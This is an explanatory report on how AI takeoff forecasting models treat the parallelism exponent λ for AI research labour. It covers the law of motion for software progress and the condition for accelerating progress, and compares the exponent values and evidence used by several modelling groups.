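# How AI takeoff models penalise parallel research, and how much the penalty changes their forecasts

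## What the parallelism exponent means

"AI takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. Researchers usually forecast its length with a small mathematical model, and most of these models centre on the point at which AI systems can do AI research without human researchers. Until then, a company can add researchers only as fast as it can hire them. Afterwards, it can add as many copies of an AI system as its computers can run.

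That number could be very large. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected this to reach many millions within a few years. The useful workforce may start out much smaller. If the first systems able to do the whole job must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Better software would shorten that thinking time and so increase the useful workforce. Anyone who builds a takeoff model therefore has to estimate how much faster research would go if AI supplied a thousand times more researchers.

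### Why the answer is less than a thousand

In ordinary production, a company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Research is different, as the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because any number of people can use an idea once someone has found it. A second team that produces the same blueprint adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up research only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

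Duplication is the loss that economists have studied longest. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call it the "stepping on toes effect". It can be accidental, as when two researchers who don't know of each other find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when several firms race to patent a faster chip although only one can win. Copies of an AI system working for a single company would have no reason to race each other for patents, but accidental duplication could be worse among them than among people because copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

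Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, install and test each improvement, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this. AI research has the same structure. A training run is partly a long sequence of computations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more sequences to run side by side, but they do not shorten any of them.

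Finally, a large workforce has to coordinate. A million AI researchers would need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. AI may find this easier than people do, because new copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. The loss from crowding could therefore be smaller for AI teams than past human research suggests.

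### The exponent and what it does to large numbers

Most modellers combine all of these losses into one number between 0 and 1, the parallelism exponent, which they write as λ (lambda). Parallel labour is research labour measured by the number of workers or AI copies active at once. If it grows by a factor of N, research goes as fast as it would if the original team had stayed the same size and each member had worked N^λ times faster. Labour measured by this equivalent speedup is called serial-equivalent labour. If λ is 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in parallel labour speeds up research as much as making the original team work ten times faster.

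The table shows the speed-up of the original team that matches a given increase in parallel labour.

| Parallelism exponent (λ) | 10 times more parallel labour | 1,000 times more parallel labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

At λ = 1 there is no loss from working in parallel, and at λ = 0 extra workers add nothing. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases effective research input by a factor of 2.5 when the workforce grows tenfold, but by a factor of 16 when it grows a thousandfold. Takeoff models deal with growth on the larger scale, so λ can have a large influence on their forecasts.

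The formula also makes the strong assumption that each doubling of the workforce brings the same proportional gain. With λ at 0.5, that gain is 41 per cent, whether the team grows from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. This extrapolation is Trammell's main objection to the standard models.

Much of the literature calls λ the "parallelization penalty", which often causes confusion because a higher λ means a smaller loss. A "penalty" of 0.7 is much milder than one of 0.1, at which a thousand times as many researchers would only double the speed of research.

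### The law of motion

Takeoff models place λ inside an equation for software progress. "Software" here covers the algorithms, training data, training methods and supporting tools that determine what AI can do with a fixed amount of computing hardware. Modellers say that software has doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system has improved in some other way that is equally useful for research. The basic equation, or law of motion, is:

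**growth rate of software = a × R^λ × S^(−β)**

The form comes from growth economics, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* credits it to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same equation, written for the absolute change in software rather than its growth rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it to technology across the whole economy.

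The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of software. If it stays constant, software doubles at regular intervals, and if it rises, the doublings come closer together. On the right, S is the current level of software and a is a constant, set so that the equation reproduces the pace of progress at the starting date.

R is research input. In the simplest version it is just labour, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, called experiment compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore combines the two as R = L^α × C^(1−α), leaving out some constants, where L is cognitive labour and C is experiment compute. The exponent α (alpha), or labour share, is the weight of labour relative to compute. If α is 0.5, doubling both doubles research input, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 41 per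 cent. If α were 1, experiment compute would not matter.

The labour share is a separate source of diminishing returns, and it compounds with λ. Suppose that λ is 0.6, α is 0.5, and a company runs a thousand times more AI researchers on the same experiment compute. The parallelism exponent reduces the thousandfold increase to a factor of 63, and the labour share reduces that to 7.9. This matches the top row of the table because the two exponents multiply to 0.3. Davidson and Houlden treat this product as a single parameter and describe it as diminishing returns to parallel labour, so a low published figure could be either λ alone or λα.

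The last term, S^(−β), accounts for improvements becoming harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. The difficulty exponent β (beta) sets how quickly this happens. If β is 0.25 and research input stays the same, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by about 16 per cent. With λ at 0.6, research input would have to rise by about a third with each doubling to keep the growth rate constant.

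Both λ and β describe diminishing returns. The parallelism exponent, λ, measures crowding at a single moment, which limits how much faster progress would be if twice as many researchers were at work today. Progress also slows over time as ideas become harder to find, and the difficulty exponent, β, determines how much slower the same researchers would advance once software had doubled. The two are hard to separate in historical data because both effects raise the number of researchers needed for the same amount of progress.

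### The feedback loop and the condition for acceleration

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as the field can recruit. Once AI does the research, L depends on software, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same hardware. Those researchers then improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how the growth in L compares with the growing difficulty of the work.

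Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, the four copies then available need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers then keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings within eight months. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down when the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

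Two copies in this example write exactly twice as many papers as one, so λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, two copies write 1.4 papers a month, and the three papers take 2.1 months, which is longer than the first doubling took. The next doubling takes 2.25 months. The process now slows down instead of accelerating, even though the papers are just as hard to write as before.

Under the law of motion, each doubling of software also doubles labour, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα) if experiment compute stays fixed. Each doubling also makes further progress harder, which multiplies the pace by 2^(−β). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last, so it is shorter only if λα is larger than β. Modellers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to software research, r = λα/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1,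 and slows if r is below 1. Epoch AI writes the ratio as λ/β because its version leaves out experiment compute, and it warns that this overstates the case for runaway growth if experiments matter.

The parameter r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r were 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software would make the software four times better. One can therefore estimate r from past data on researchers and efficiency gains, without first knowing λ, α or β.

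Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes only about 3 per cent less time than the previous one, so progress accelerates gently at first. If λ were 0.4 and the other two values stayed the same, r would drop to 0.8 and progress would slow from the beginning. Whether to change β along with λ is a separate and important decision.

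Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Forethought works through a case with r at 0.7 in which the first software doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Even with r above 1, progress could not accelerate forever. Davidson and Houlden let r fall towards zero as software approaches the limits of what a given amount of hardware can do. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that each turn of the loop takes some physical time, and that the acceleration would probably end once nobody can shorten it any further.

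The condition also assumes that only software improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between different fields of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. As with r > 1, explosive growth in this model requires the combined strength of the loops to overcome diminishing returns.

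### Takeoff speed and the date of arrival

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. It doesn't measure when AI reaches the first level. AI could take a long time to reach that level and then improve quickly, or it could automate its own research soon and then improve only slowly.

The expected start of an AI takeoff can move later while a fast takeoff becomes slightly more likely, as happened in the forecasts that accompany the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the model, takeoff starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI able to replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. It ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.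 In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of concerns about errors in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland also raised the probability of reaching superintelligence less than a year after the Automated Coder from 26 to 30 per cent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research.

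The parallelism exponent, λ, can affect both the arrival date and the length of the takeoff, depending on where a model begins. The AI Futures group simulates progress from the present day with the same formulas throughout, so a change in λ can shift both. Davidson and Houlden begin on the day AI fully automates AI research, so their forecast has no arrival date for λ to change. They report speed as compression, giving a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, will fit into less than one year.

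## Which inputs the exponent applies to

The law of motion raises research input to the power λ, but research input has several parts. A developer can run more copies of an AI system, make each copy think faster, make the copies better at choosing experiments, or buy more computers for the experiments. Crowding clearly applies to the number of copies. Each modeller chooses whether to apply it to the other parts too, so two models with the same λ can produce quite different forecasts.

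### Exponents on everything at once

Some modellers penalise all research input together. Tom Davidson did this in a 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output. One covers ordinary goods and services, one covers hardware research and one covers software research. Each takes capital, labour and effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the software that runs on it), together with the share of tasks that AI can do. At every time step, Davidson raises the output of each research function to λ and adds the result to a running total for that field:

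**new cumulative total = old cumulative total + R^λ**

The exponent λ applies to R, the whole flow of research input in that step, so it covers the people, the AI workers and the equipment they use. Hardware and software improve as their cumulative research totals grow. With λ at 0.7, Davidson's default, if a laboratory doubled all three inputs, its total would grow only 1.6 times as fast.

Two economists, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same arrangement to ask whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. In the symbols of the law of motion, their equation is:

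**rate of change of software = θ × S^(1−β) × F(C, L)^λ**

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and F combines experiment compute, C, with labour, L. Labour is the number of human researchers plus the AI copies the developer can run. To get the number of copies, Whitfill and Wu multiply the computing power available for running AI by the quality of the software, then divide by the computing power that one copy needs. Because λ is an exponent on the whole of F, it penalises experiment compute as well as labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also applies λ to the combined output of many research tasks, some of which only people can do, but that output does not depend on experiment compute.

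Davidson and Houlden follow the same pattern in their law of motion for the period after AI fully automates AI research. Since R is L^α × C^(1−α), raising R to λ gives labour an exponent of λα and compute λ(1−α). Both exponents are 0.3 at their central values, so a tenfold increase in experiment compute would double the pace of progress. If λ applied to labour alone, the same increase would raise the pace 3.2 times. Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed after automation, so this choice doesn't change their forecast, but it would change the forecast of a model in which the stock of hardware keeps growing.

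A reason to penalise compute too is that if a company runs a thousand experiments at once, some will duplicate others, and many would have been better if their designers had first seen the results of the rest. This loss may be smaller than the loss from crowding researchers. The AI Futures forecasters give experiment compute its own exponent, 0.65 by default, and use λ only for labour.

### Exponents on labour alone

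Davidson and Houlden themselves switch to a narrower version when they estimate the initial speed-up. There they write:

**growth rate of software = L^α × C^(1−α) × S^(−β), where L = (number of parallel researchers)^λ**

Only the number of researchers now carries the penalty. If every researcher thinks twice as fast, L doubles.

The exponent has a narrower target still in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, whose builders separate coding from research taste. Faster coding lets a project carry out experiments sooner, while better taste helps it set research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model adds human and AI labour on each coding task, combines the tasks into one quantity of coding labour, and then applies the exponent, which is about 0.5 by default:

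**serial-equivalent coding labour = (coding labour)^λ**

A further formula combines this with experiment compute to give the rate at which the project gets through experiments. Research taste multiplies that rate in full, without an exponent:

**research effort = research taste × experiment throughput**

Doubling research taste therefore doubles research effort. Doubling coding labour raises its serial equivalent by only 41 per cent, and research effort by less than that because experiment compute also limits the work. The forecasters expect improvements in taste, more than extra coders, to drive any explosion in capabilities, so λ does not apply to most of what drives progress in the late stages of their model.

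Within coding, however, the group does not separate the number of coders from their speed, so an AI coder that works thirty times faster counts the same as thirty AI coders. Human and AI coders also share one exponent, although the group accepts that AI systems should ideally have their own, since they may coordinate better than people.

A simpler model has one exponent doing several jobs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026 for an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives this equation:

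**rate of change of software = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^ζ × S^(1−β)**

L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. Kwa calls the labour exponent α, but this report uses a instead because the exponent isn't a labour share. It covers every source of diminishing returns to labour, so it corresponds to the product λα in Davidson and Houlden. Kwa's assumptions put it between roughly 0.1 and 0.35.

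People in this model work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 99 per cent automation it gets a hundred times as much, which, with an exponent of 0.2, makes research 2.5 times faster before any growth in compute. AI labour does not appear in the equation because Kwa assumes that automated tasks are never the bottleneck, whether the AI systems are very fast or just very numerous. The forecast therefore depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, but not on the number of copies or the speed of each copy.

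### Thirty copies, each thinking thirty times faster

Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation shows the effect of these choices most clearly. In their example, AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times faster than a person, which they describe as a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. If the labour share, α, is 0.5 and experiment compute is fixed, software progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in serial-equivalent labour.

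Suppose first that λ applies only to the number of copies. Thirty times as many researchers then count as 30^λ, and the thirtyfold gain in speed counts in full:

**speed-up = (30^λ × 30)^0.5**

With λ at 0.6, 30^0.6 is 7.7. Multiplying by 30 gives 231, and the square root of 231 is 15. Davidson and Houlden reach the same answer by multiplying a gain of 2.8 from the extra copies by a gain of 5.5 from the extra speed. (Their text prints the exponent for the copies as α to the power λ, but 2.8 is the result of multiplying α by λ.)

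If λ applies to thinking speed as well, the two thirties merge into a single 900:

**speed-up = (900^λ)^0.5**

With λ still at 0.6, 900^0.6 is 59, and the square root of 59 is 7.7.

| λ | Serial-equivalent labour, λ on copies only | Speed-up | Serial-equivalent labour, λ on copies and speed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83 | 9 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 231 | 15 | 59 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 900 | 30 | 900 | 30 |

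At Davidson and Houlden's value of λ = 0.6, extending the exponent to thinking speed halves the speed-up, but lowering λ to 0.3 while still applying it to copies alone reduces the speed-up by only 40 per cent. The choice of inputs matters more as λ falls and crowding gets stronger. The two readings agree at λ = 1, where there is no penalty, and differ more than threefold at λ = 0.3.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, doubling the initial speed-up makes the entire software explosion happen twice as fast, so halving it makes the explosion take twice as long. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months. The first doubling after automation then takes about six days with a speed-up of 15, about twelve days with 7.7, and about a month with 2.8.

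Davidson and Houlden also draw on a survey that asked five AI researchers how much such a system would accelerate AI progress. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Assuming that software accounts for half of all progress, Davidson and Houlden convert this average to a tenfold speed-up of software progress. When the researchers estimated each source of gain separately, the converted figure was 28. Both figures are above the 7.7 that comes from penalising speed as well as numbers, but five people's guesses about a system that doesn't exist are weak evidence for either reading. Davidson and Houlden choose a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. The figures in the table, from 2.8 to 30, cover nearly all of that range.

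Whether λ covers speed as well as copies probably matters less after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase in effective compute would bring 1,000 times more copies, each thinking 4 times faster and with better abilities. With λ at 0.6, and ignoring the better abilities, this multiplies serial-equivalent labour by 252 if the exponent covers only copies and by 145 if it also covers speed, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio for the initial jump is 3.9, because speed makes up a much larger part of that change.

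### Tools that make the same researchers faster

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, objected that Davidson's 2023 model applies its "parallelization penalty" to all research input, whatever made the input grow, although the name suggests a penalty for working at the same time. His example was an AI tool that automates coding. If coding takes up half of the research cycle, the same researchers get through each cycle twice as fast, with no extra crowding because nobody has joined the team. But a model that enters this as a doubling of research input and raises it to the power 0.7 yields a speed-up of 1.6. If the tool did nine tenths of the work, the researchers would go ten times faster, and the model would yield a speed-up of 5.

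The same objection applies to Kwa's equation. L / (1 − f) rises because researchers no longer spend time on tasks that AI can do, and a researcher who skips half the steps in a project can finish it in half the time. Kwa treats this gain as extra parallel labour and applies the exponent to all of it. The exponent is low partly because labour plays a limited role relative to compute, which would also limit a faster researcher. But the part of the penalty that reflects crowding does not seem to apply here.

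Greenblatt's way of counting labour provides an answer to Kokotajlo. It measures all labour in serial-equivalent terms, so λ applies to growth in headcount but not to gains in speed. For example, Greenblatt estimated that the labour force working on language models had been doubling each year, after allowing for a fall in average quality. With λ at 0.7, this was equivalent to making the original staff 1.6 times as fast each year.

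Conversely, a researcher who works s times faster is worth s^(1/λ) researchers at normal speed. With λ at 0.7, a researcher working twice as fast is worth about 2.7 at normal speed. If a modeller enters 2.7 as the increase in parallel labour, the exponent turns it back into 2, and the answer is right even though λ applies to everything. The error Kokotajlo found comes from entering 2 instead.

This also reconciles Davidson and Houlden's two equations. In their law of motion, labour is proportional to software, which they measure in equivalent parallel copies, so gains in speed enter as extra copies. With λ at 0.6, a thirtyfold gain in speed is worth a 290-fold increase in copies, so 30 copies at that speed are worth about 8,700 ordinary researchers. Raising 8,700 to the power of 0.6 gives 231, the same figure as in the table. The 900-fold increase that they quote counts only how much thinking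 gets done. Putting 900 into the law of motion would give about 59 and make the two equations seem to disagree.

The AI Futures group uses this conversion in its estimate of current AI tools. Early in 2026, its median guess was that coding assistants were worth as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers, along with the staff needed to coordinate them. With λ at 0.5, that is equivalent to making the existing engineers 1.3 times faster. The exponent is appropriate here because the question was about extra engineers.

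Greenblatt's conversion holds only to the extent that speed and numbers can replace each other, and at low values of λ it gives ratios that are hard to believe. If λ is 0.3, one researcher who thinks thirty times faster is equivalent to 84,000 ordinary ones. No past research effort provides a direct test of such a ratio. When each step has to wait for the one before it, as in Trammell's example of improving a robot factory, faster workers can finish sooner, but no number of extra workers may be able to match them. It is safer to keep speed and numbers separate in the equation than to convert one into the other.

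### Counting the compute limit twice

Crowding belongs in λ and a shortage of experiment compute belongs in α, but evidence about research teams often mixes them.

Suppose that a laboratory doubles its research staff without buying any computers, and progress becomes 23 per cent faster. This implies an exponent of 0.3, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. But that figure already includes the effect of the compute shortage, so it measures the product of λ and the labour share α. If λ were 0.6 and the laboratory had also doubled its computers, progress would have become 52 per cent faster. A modeller who mistakes the 0.3 for λ and multiplies it by a labour share of 0.5 gets an exponent of 0.15. A thousandfold increase in AI researchers then speeds up progress 2.8 times instead of 7.9 times.

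Limits other than compute can also affect the choice of λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats shortages of human labour, experiment compute, inference compute (the computing power that runs the AI researchers) and training compute as separate reasons why a growing stock of AI might do less and less to improve software. For example, if AI can do only part of the research process, adding more AI helps less and less because people cannot keep up with the rest. A modeller who attributes this slowdown to crowding will choose a low λ. If the model also has a term for the tasks that AI can't do, the slowdown is counted twice.

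Kwa's single labour exponent avoids one form of this error because it is meant to cover both crowding and the labour share. Adding a separate λ would count crowding twice. But the combined exponent can make the results hard to interpret. In Kwa's average simulation, compute per human or AI coder falls over time, which looks like a growing shortage of compute. Once each input is raised to its exponent, however, the ratio of compute to labour rises, and growth in compute adds more to research than growth in labour does. The number of coders grows quickly, but with an exponent of 0.35 or less, that growth adds little to research.

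Whether λ applies inside or outside the function that combines labour and experiment compute also changes how it interacts with a hard limit on compute. Whitfill and Wu's function F allows the two inputs to be substitutes, so that plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, or complements, so that a fixed amount of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve. Suppose that unlimited labour could raise F at most tenfold. With λ outside F, as they have it, a λ of 0.6 lowers the maximum speed-up in progress from tenfold to about fourfold, and a λ of 0.3 lowers it to about twofold. If λ applied to labour inside F, unlimited labour would still give the full tenfold gain, but getting close to it would take far more workers. Putting λ outside F therefore assumes that crowding reduces the value of experiments too. If λ was set low only because researchers need compute, this counts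 the compute limit twice, because F already includes it.

Whitfill and Wu show that λ does not always affect whether progress accelerates. If labour and compute are substitutes, software grows explosively when λ > β. In the intermediate case that Davidson and Houlden assume, the condition is λα > β, which is the same as r > 1. If labour and compute are complements, growth is explosive only if β is below zero, whatever the value of λ. A negative β would mean that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

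To find out which case applies, they looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between research staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, as the price of compute fell relative to wages. Because λ is outside F, it penalises staff and compute equally and doesn't affect which mix is cheapest, so they could estimate how easily one replaces the other without knowing λ. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes staff and compute strong substitutes. When they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

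The data are too limited to settle this question. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Without better data, a forecaster who puts λ outside F cannot tell whether its value determines if growth is explosive or only how fast progress can get before compute limits it.

### Simulating research teams instead

A modeller can also drop the exponent and describe how research teams spend their time. The AI Futures forecasters have tried this in a simulation that *Pseudocode for the model* describes. It has ten research teams, which stand in for a whole company, and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own times for designing the experiment, designing the software, writing the code, running it and analysing the results, as well as an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. The simulation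 draws these numbers at random from skewed distributions, so a few experiments are much longer or much more valuable than the rest.

A team can do only one piece of design, coding or analysis at a time. If one of its experiments has finished running, the team analyses it, and the company's algorithms improve by that experiment's gain. If none has finished and fewer than three are running, the team prepares another. Research taste determines which one it picks. A team with a taste of 5 looks at five random experiments and chooses the one with the largest gain relative to the time the team must spend on it, ignoring how long the experiment will run.

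Better algorithms then speed up the teams' work on a schedule that the forecasters set by hand. They do not shorten an experiment's basic running time, although better monitoring can reduce the time lost to it.

Diminishing returns follow from these rules without any λ. In a hypothetical example, each experiment needs two weeks of preparation, four weeks of running and one week of analysis. The team can prepare new work while earlier experiments run, so it finishes one every three weeks. If AI makes preparation and analysis thirty times faster, each experiment takes less than a day of the team's time. But if only three experiments can run at once, each still for four weeks, the team finishes one about every ten days, 2.2 times as often as before. Infinitely fast thinking would raise that only to 2.25 times. If thirty experiments could run at once, the same thirtyfold speedup would make the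 team about twenty times as productive.

The simulation separates thinking speed from the number of teams, which a single exponent on all labour cannot do. It also reverses the usual treatment. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the initial speed-up, crowding limits the value of adding researchers but not of speeding them up. In the simulation, the time experiments take soon limits the gains from faster thinking. Adding teams would face no such limit, because the rules don't make teams duplicate work or spend time coordinating.

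The simulation captures only the part of the parallelism problem caused by steps that must wait for other steps. Because the number of teams stays at ten, forecasters can represent a developer's million AI copies only through the speed schedule, so they must still decide how much speed the copies are worth, which λ was supposed to determine. The limit of three experiments is also a guess with a large effect, and the document notes that it should probably rise over time. The limit could represent how much a team can keep track of or how much compute it has. If it represents compute, adding a separate limit on experiment compute would count the same shortage twice.

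## Which value to choose and on what evidence

Forecasters who keep the exponent, instead of simulating research teams, have mostly set it between 0.4 and 0.7. A thousandfold increase in parallel labour has the same effect as making the original team 16 times faster at 0.4, and 126 times faster at 0.7. Forecasters first chose 0.7, citing a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, and several of the later choices are adjustments to that value.

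### The values in use

| Model or forecaster | Date | Exponent | What it applies to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | 2023 | 0.7 | All research input, for hardware and for software | Besiroglu's thesis |
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | 0.7, then about 0.55 | Research labour, adjusted for quality | Davidson's value, then a thought experiment |
| Davidson, replying to Greenblatt | Early 2025 | 0.4 | Research labour, perhaps including the effect of limited compute | Little evidence either way |
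| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | 0.6 | All research input in the main equation, but only the number of researchers in the initial speed-up | None: a footnote says they know of no good evidence |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | About 0.5 | Coding labour of people and AI together | A default, though the forecasters think AI should ideally have its own value |
| METR's model | February 2026 | About 0.1 to 0.35 | Human labour on tasks that AI cannot do | Kwa's assumption, which also covers the labour share |

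METR's exponent must be divided by the labour share before it can be compared with the others. If the labour share is 0.5, Kwa's range corresponds to a λ of 0.2 to 0.7, which covers every other value in the table. Davidson and Houlden's product λα, 0.3, is near the top of Kwa's range, so the two models differ much less than their published numbers do.

The values between 0.4 and 0.7 roughly agree, but they are not independent estimates. Davidson contributed to three of them, and Greenblatt took 0.7 directly from Davidson's model. Greenblatt and Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, both gave feedback on Davidson and Houlden's paper. That paper uses 0.6, but its footnote refers readers to the notes on Davidson's 2023 model for a discussion of the parameter, and those notes give the case for 0.7.

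In each simulation, Davidson and Houlden draw the product λα from a wide range, 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. With a labour share of 0.5, this means a λ of between 0.3 and 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which is the opposite of crowding, so the top of their range makes sense only if the labour share is 0.6 or more. They call this parameter less important than their other three because, in their model, it affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down but not which of the two happens.

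### Where 0.7 came from

The online playground for Davidson's 2023 model, where users can change the inputs, cites Besiroglu's thesis in its note on the exponent. Trent Kannegieter, whose review argued that the model's timelines were too short, checked the citation and found much lower numbers. He reads the thesis as estimating the exponent at between 0.02 and 0.13. The cited page also mentions a value of about 0.2 from earlier economic research, but only to contrast it with the thesis's own results.

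With a thousand times more parallel labour, research goes 4 times faster if the exponent is 0.2, 2.5 times faster if it is 0.13, and only 15 per cent faster if it is 0.02. Kannegieter concluded that the penalty should be much harsher than Davidson's default, a change that delays the model's forecasts by a few years.

Kannegieter seems to be right that the citation does not support 0.7. But the lower numbers don't measure crowding within an AI company either. According to What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter about innovation research, Besiroglu counted the people who had published papers in each area of machine learning and tracked progress with standard benchmarks, such as accuracy at classifying a fixed set of images. Research effort grew, but the growth rate of progress did not visibly increase.

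Flat progress with rising effort is consistent with a very low λ, but also with a higher λ and a high β. Counting authors probably also makes crowding look worse than it is, because someone who applies an existing image classifier to photographs of crops counts as much as someone who invents a better classifier. If most newcomers to a field do applied work, the number of authors can grow tenfold while the number of people improving the methods grows much less.

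The figure of 0.2 comes from economics. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis to measure how strongly the production of new knowledge responds to added resources, because those results varied so much. The studies in this literature also measure different things. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate equations like the law of motion, note that some studies measure input by spending and others by the number of researchers, while output may be measured by patents or by productivity.

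Several of the effects that such studies pick up would not apply to a company running copies of its own AI:

- When a whole economy doubles its research spending, it bids up the wages of researchers and gets less than twice as much research.
- The extra researchers may be less able than the ones already at work.
- Firms repeat each other's work because they keep their results secret.

An exponent estimated from such data reflects all of these losses as well as crowding, so it is probably too low for forecasting what a single company could do with a million copies.

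Greenblatt's figures for AI developers show how much the quality of recruits can affect the exponent. Greenblatt estimates that headcount roughly tripled each year while useful labour doubled, and that the doubling gave a 1.6-fold speed-up at a λ of 0.7. A modeller who compared that speed-up with the tripled headcount would infer an exponent of 0.44. Copies of an AI system don't become less able as a company runs more of them, so in this example 0.7 is the better exponent for AI labour.

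Kannegieter also gave three reasons to expect AI research to be unusually wasteful. Inexperienced investors would fund hopeless projects, rival companies would duplicate one another's work, and so would rival countries. Kokotajlo replied that many other industries have the same problems, and that Kannegieter had not shown that AI was worse. Kannegieter accepted that some of these problems are common but argued that AI attracts more hype. Kokotajlo agreed but did not expect this to change the overall result much.

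These reasons matter more for some models than for others. Davidson's 2023 model covers research across the world, where rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden model one developer that uses its own AI internally, so most of this duplication occurs outside their model. A modeller could reasonably choose a lower λ for Davidson's 2023 model than for Davidson and Houlden's.

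### Estimates with error bars

Besiroglu returned to the problem with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho when all three were at Epoch AI. They took a version of the law of motion that leaves out experiment compute and fitted it to data from six areas. The equation alone describes perfectly smooth progress, so they added random variation, then looked for the values of λ and β that best explained each area's history.

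| Area | Research input | Measure of progress | λ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | Productivity | 1.33 | Standard error 0.82 |
| Stockfish chess engine, 2013–2024 | Tests completed per day | Computing needed for a given playing strength | 0.39 | Standard error 0.08 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | Efficiency of software | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
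| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | Training data needed | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | Efficiency of software | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | Efficiency of software | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

The ranges in the last four rows each cover 90 per cent of the probability.

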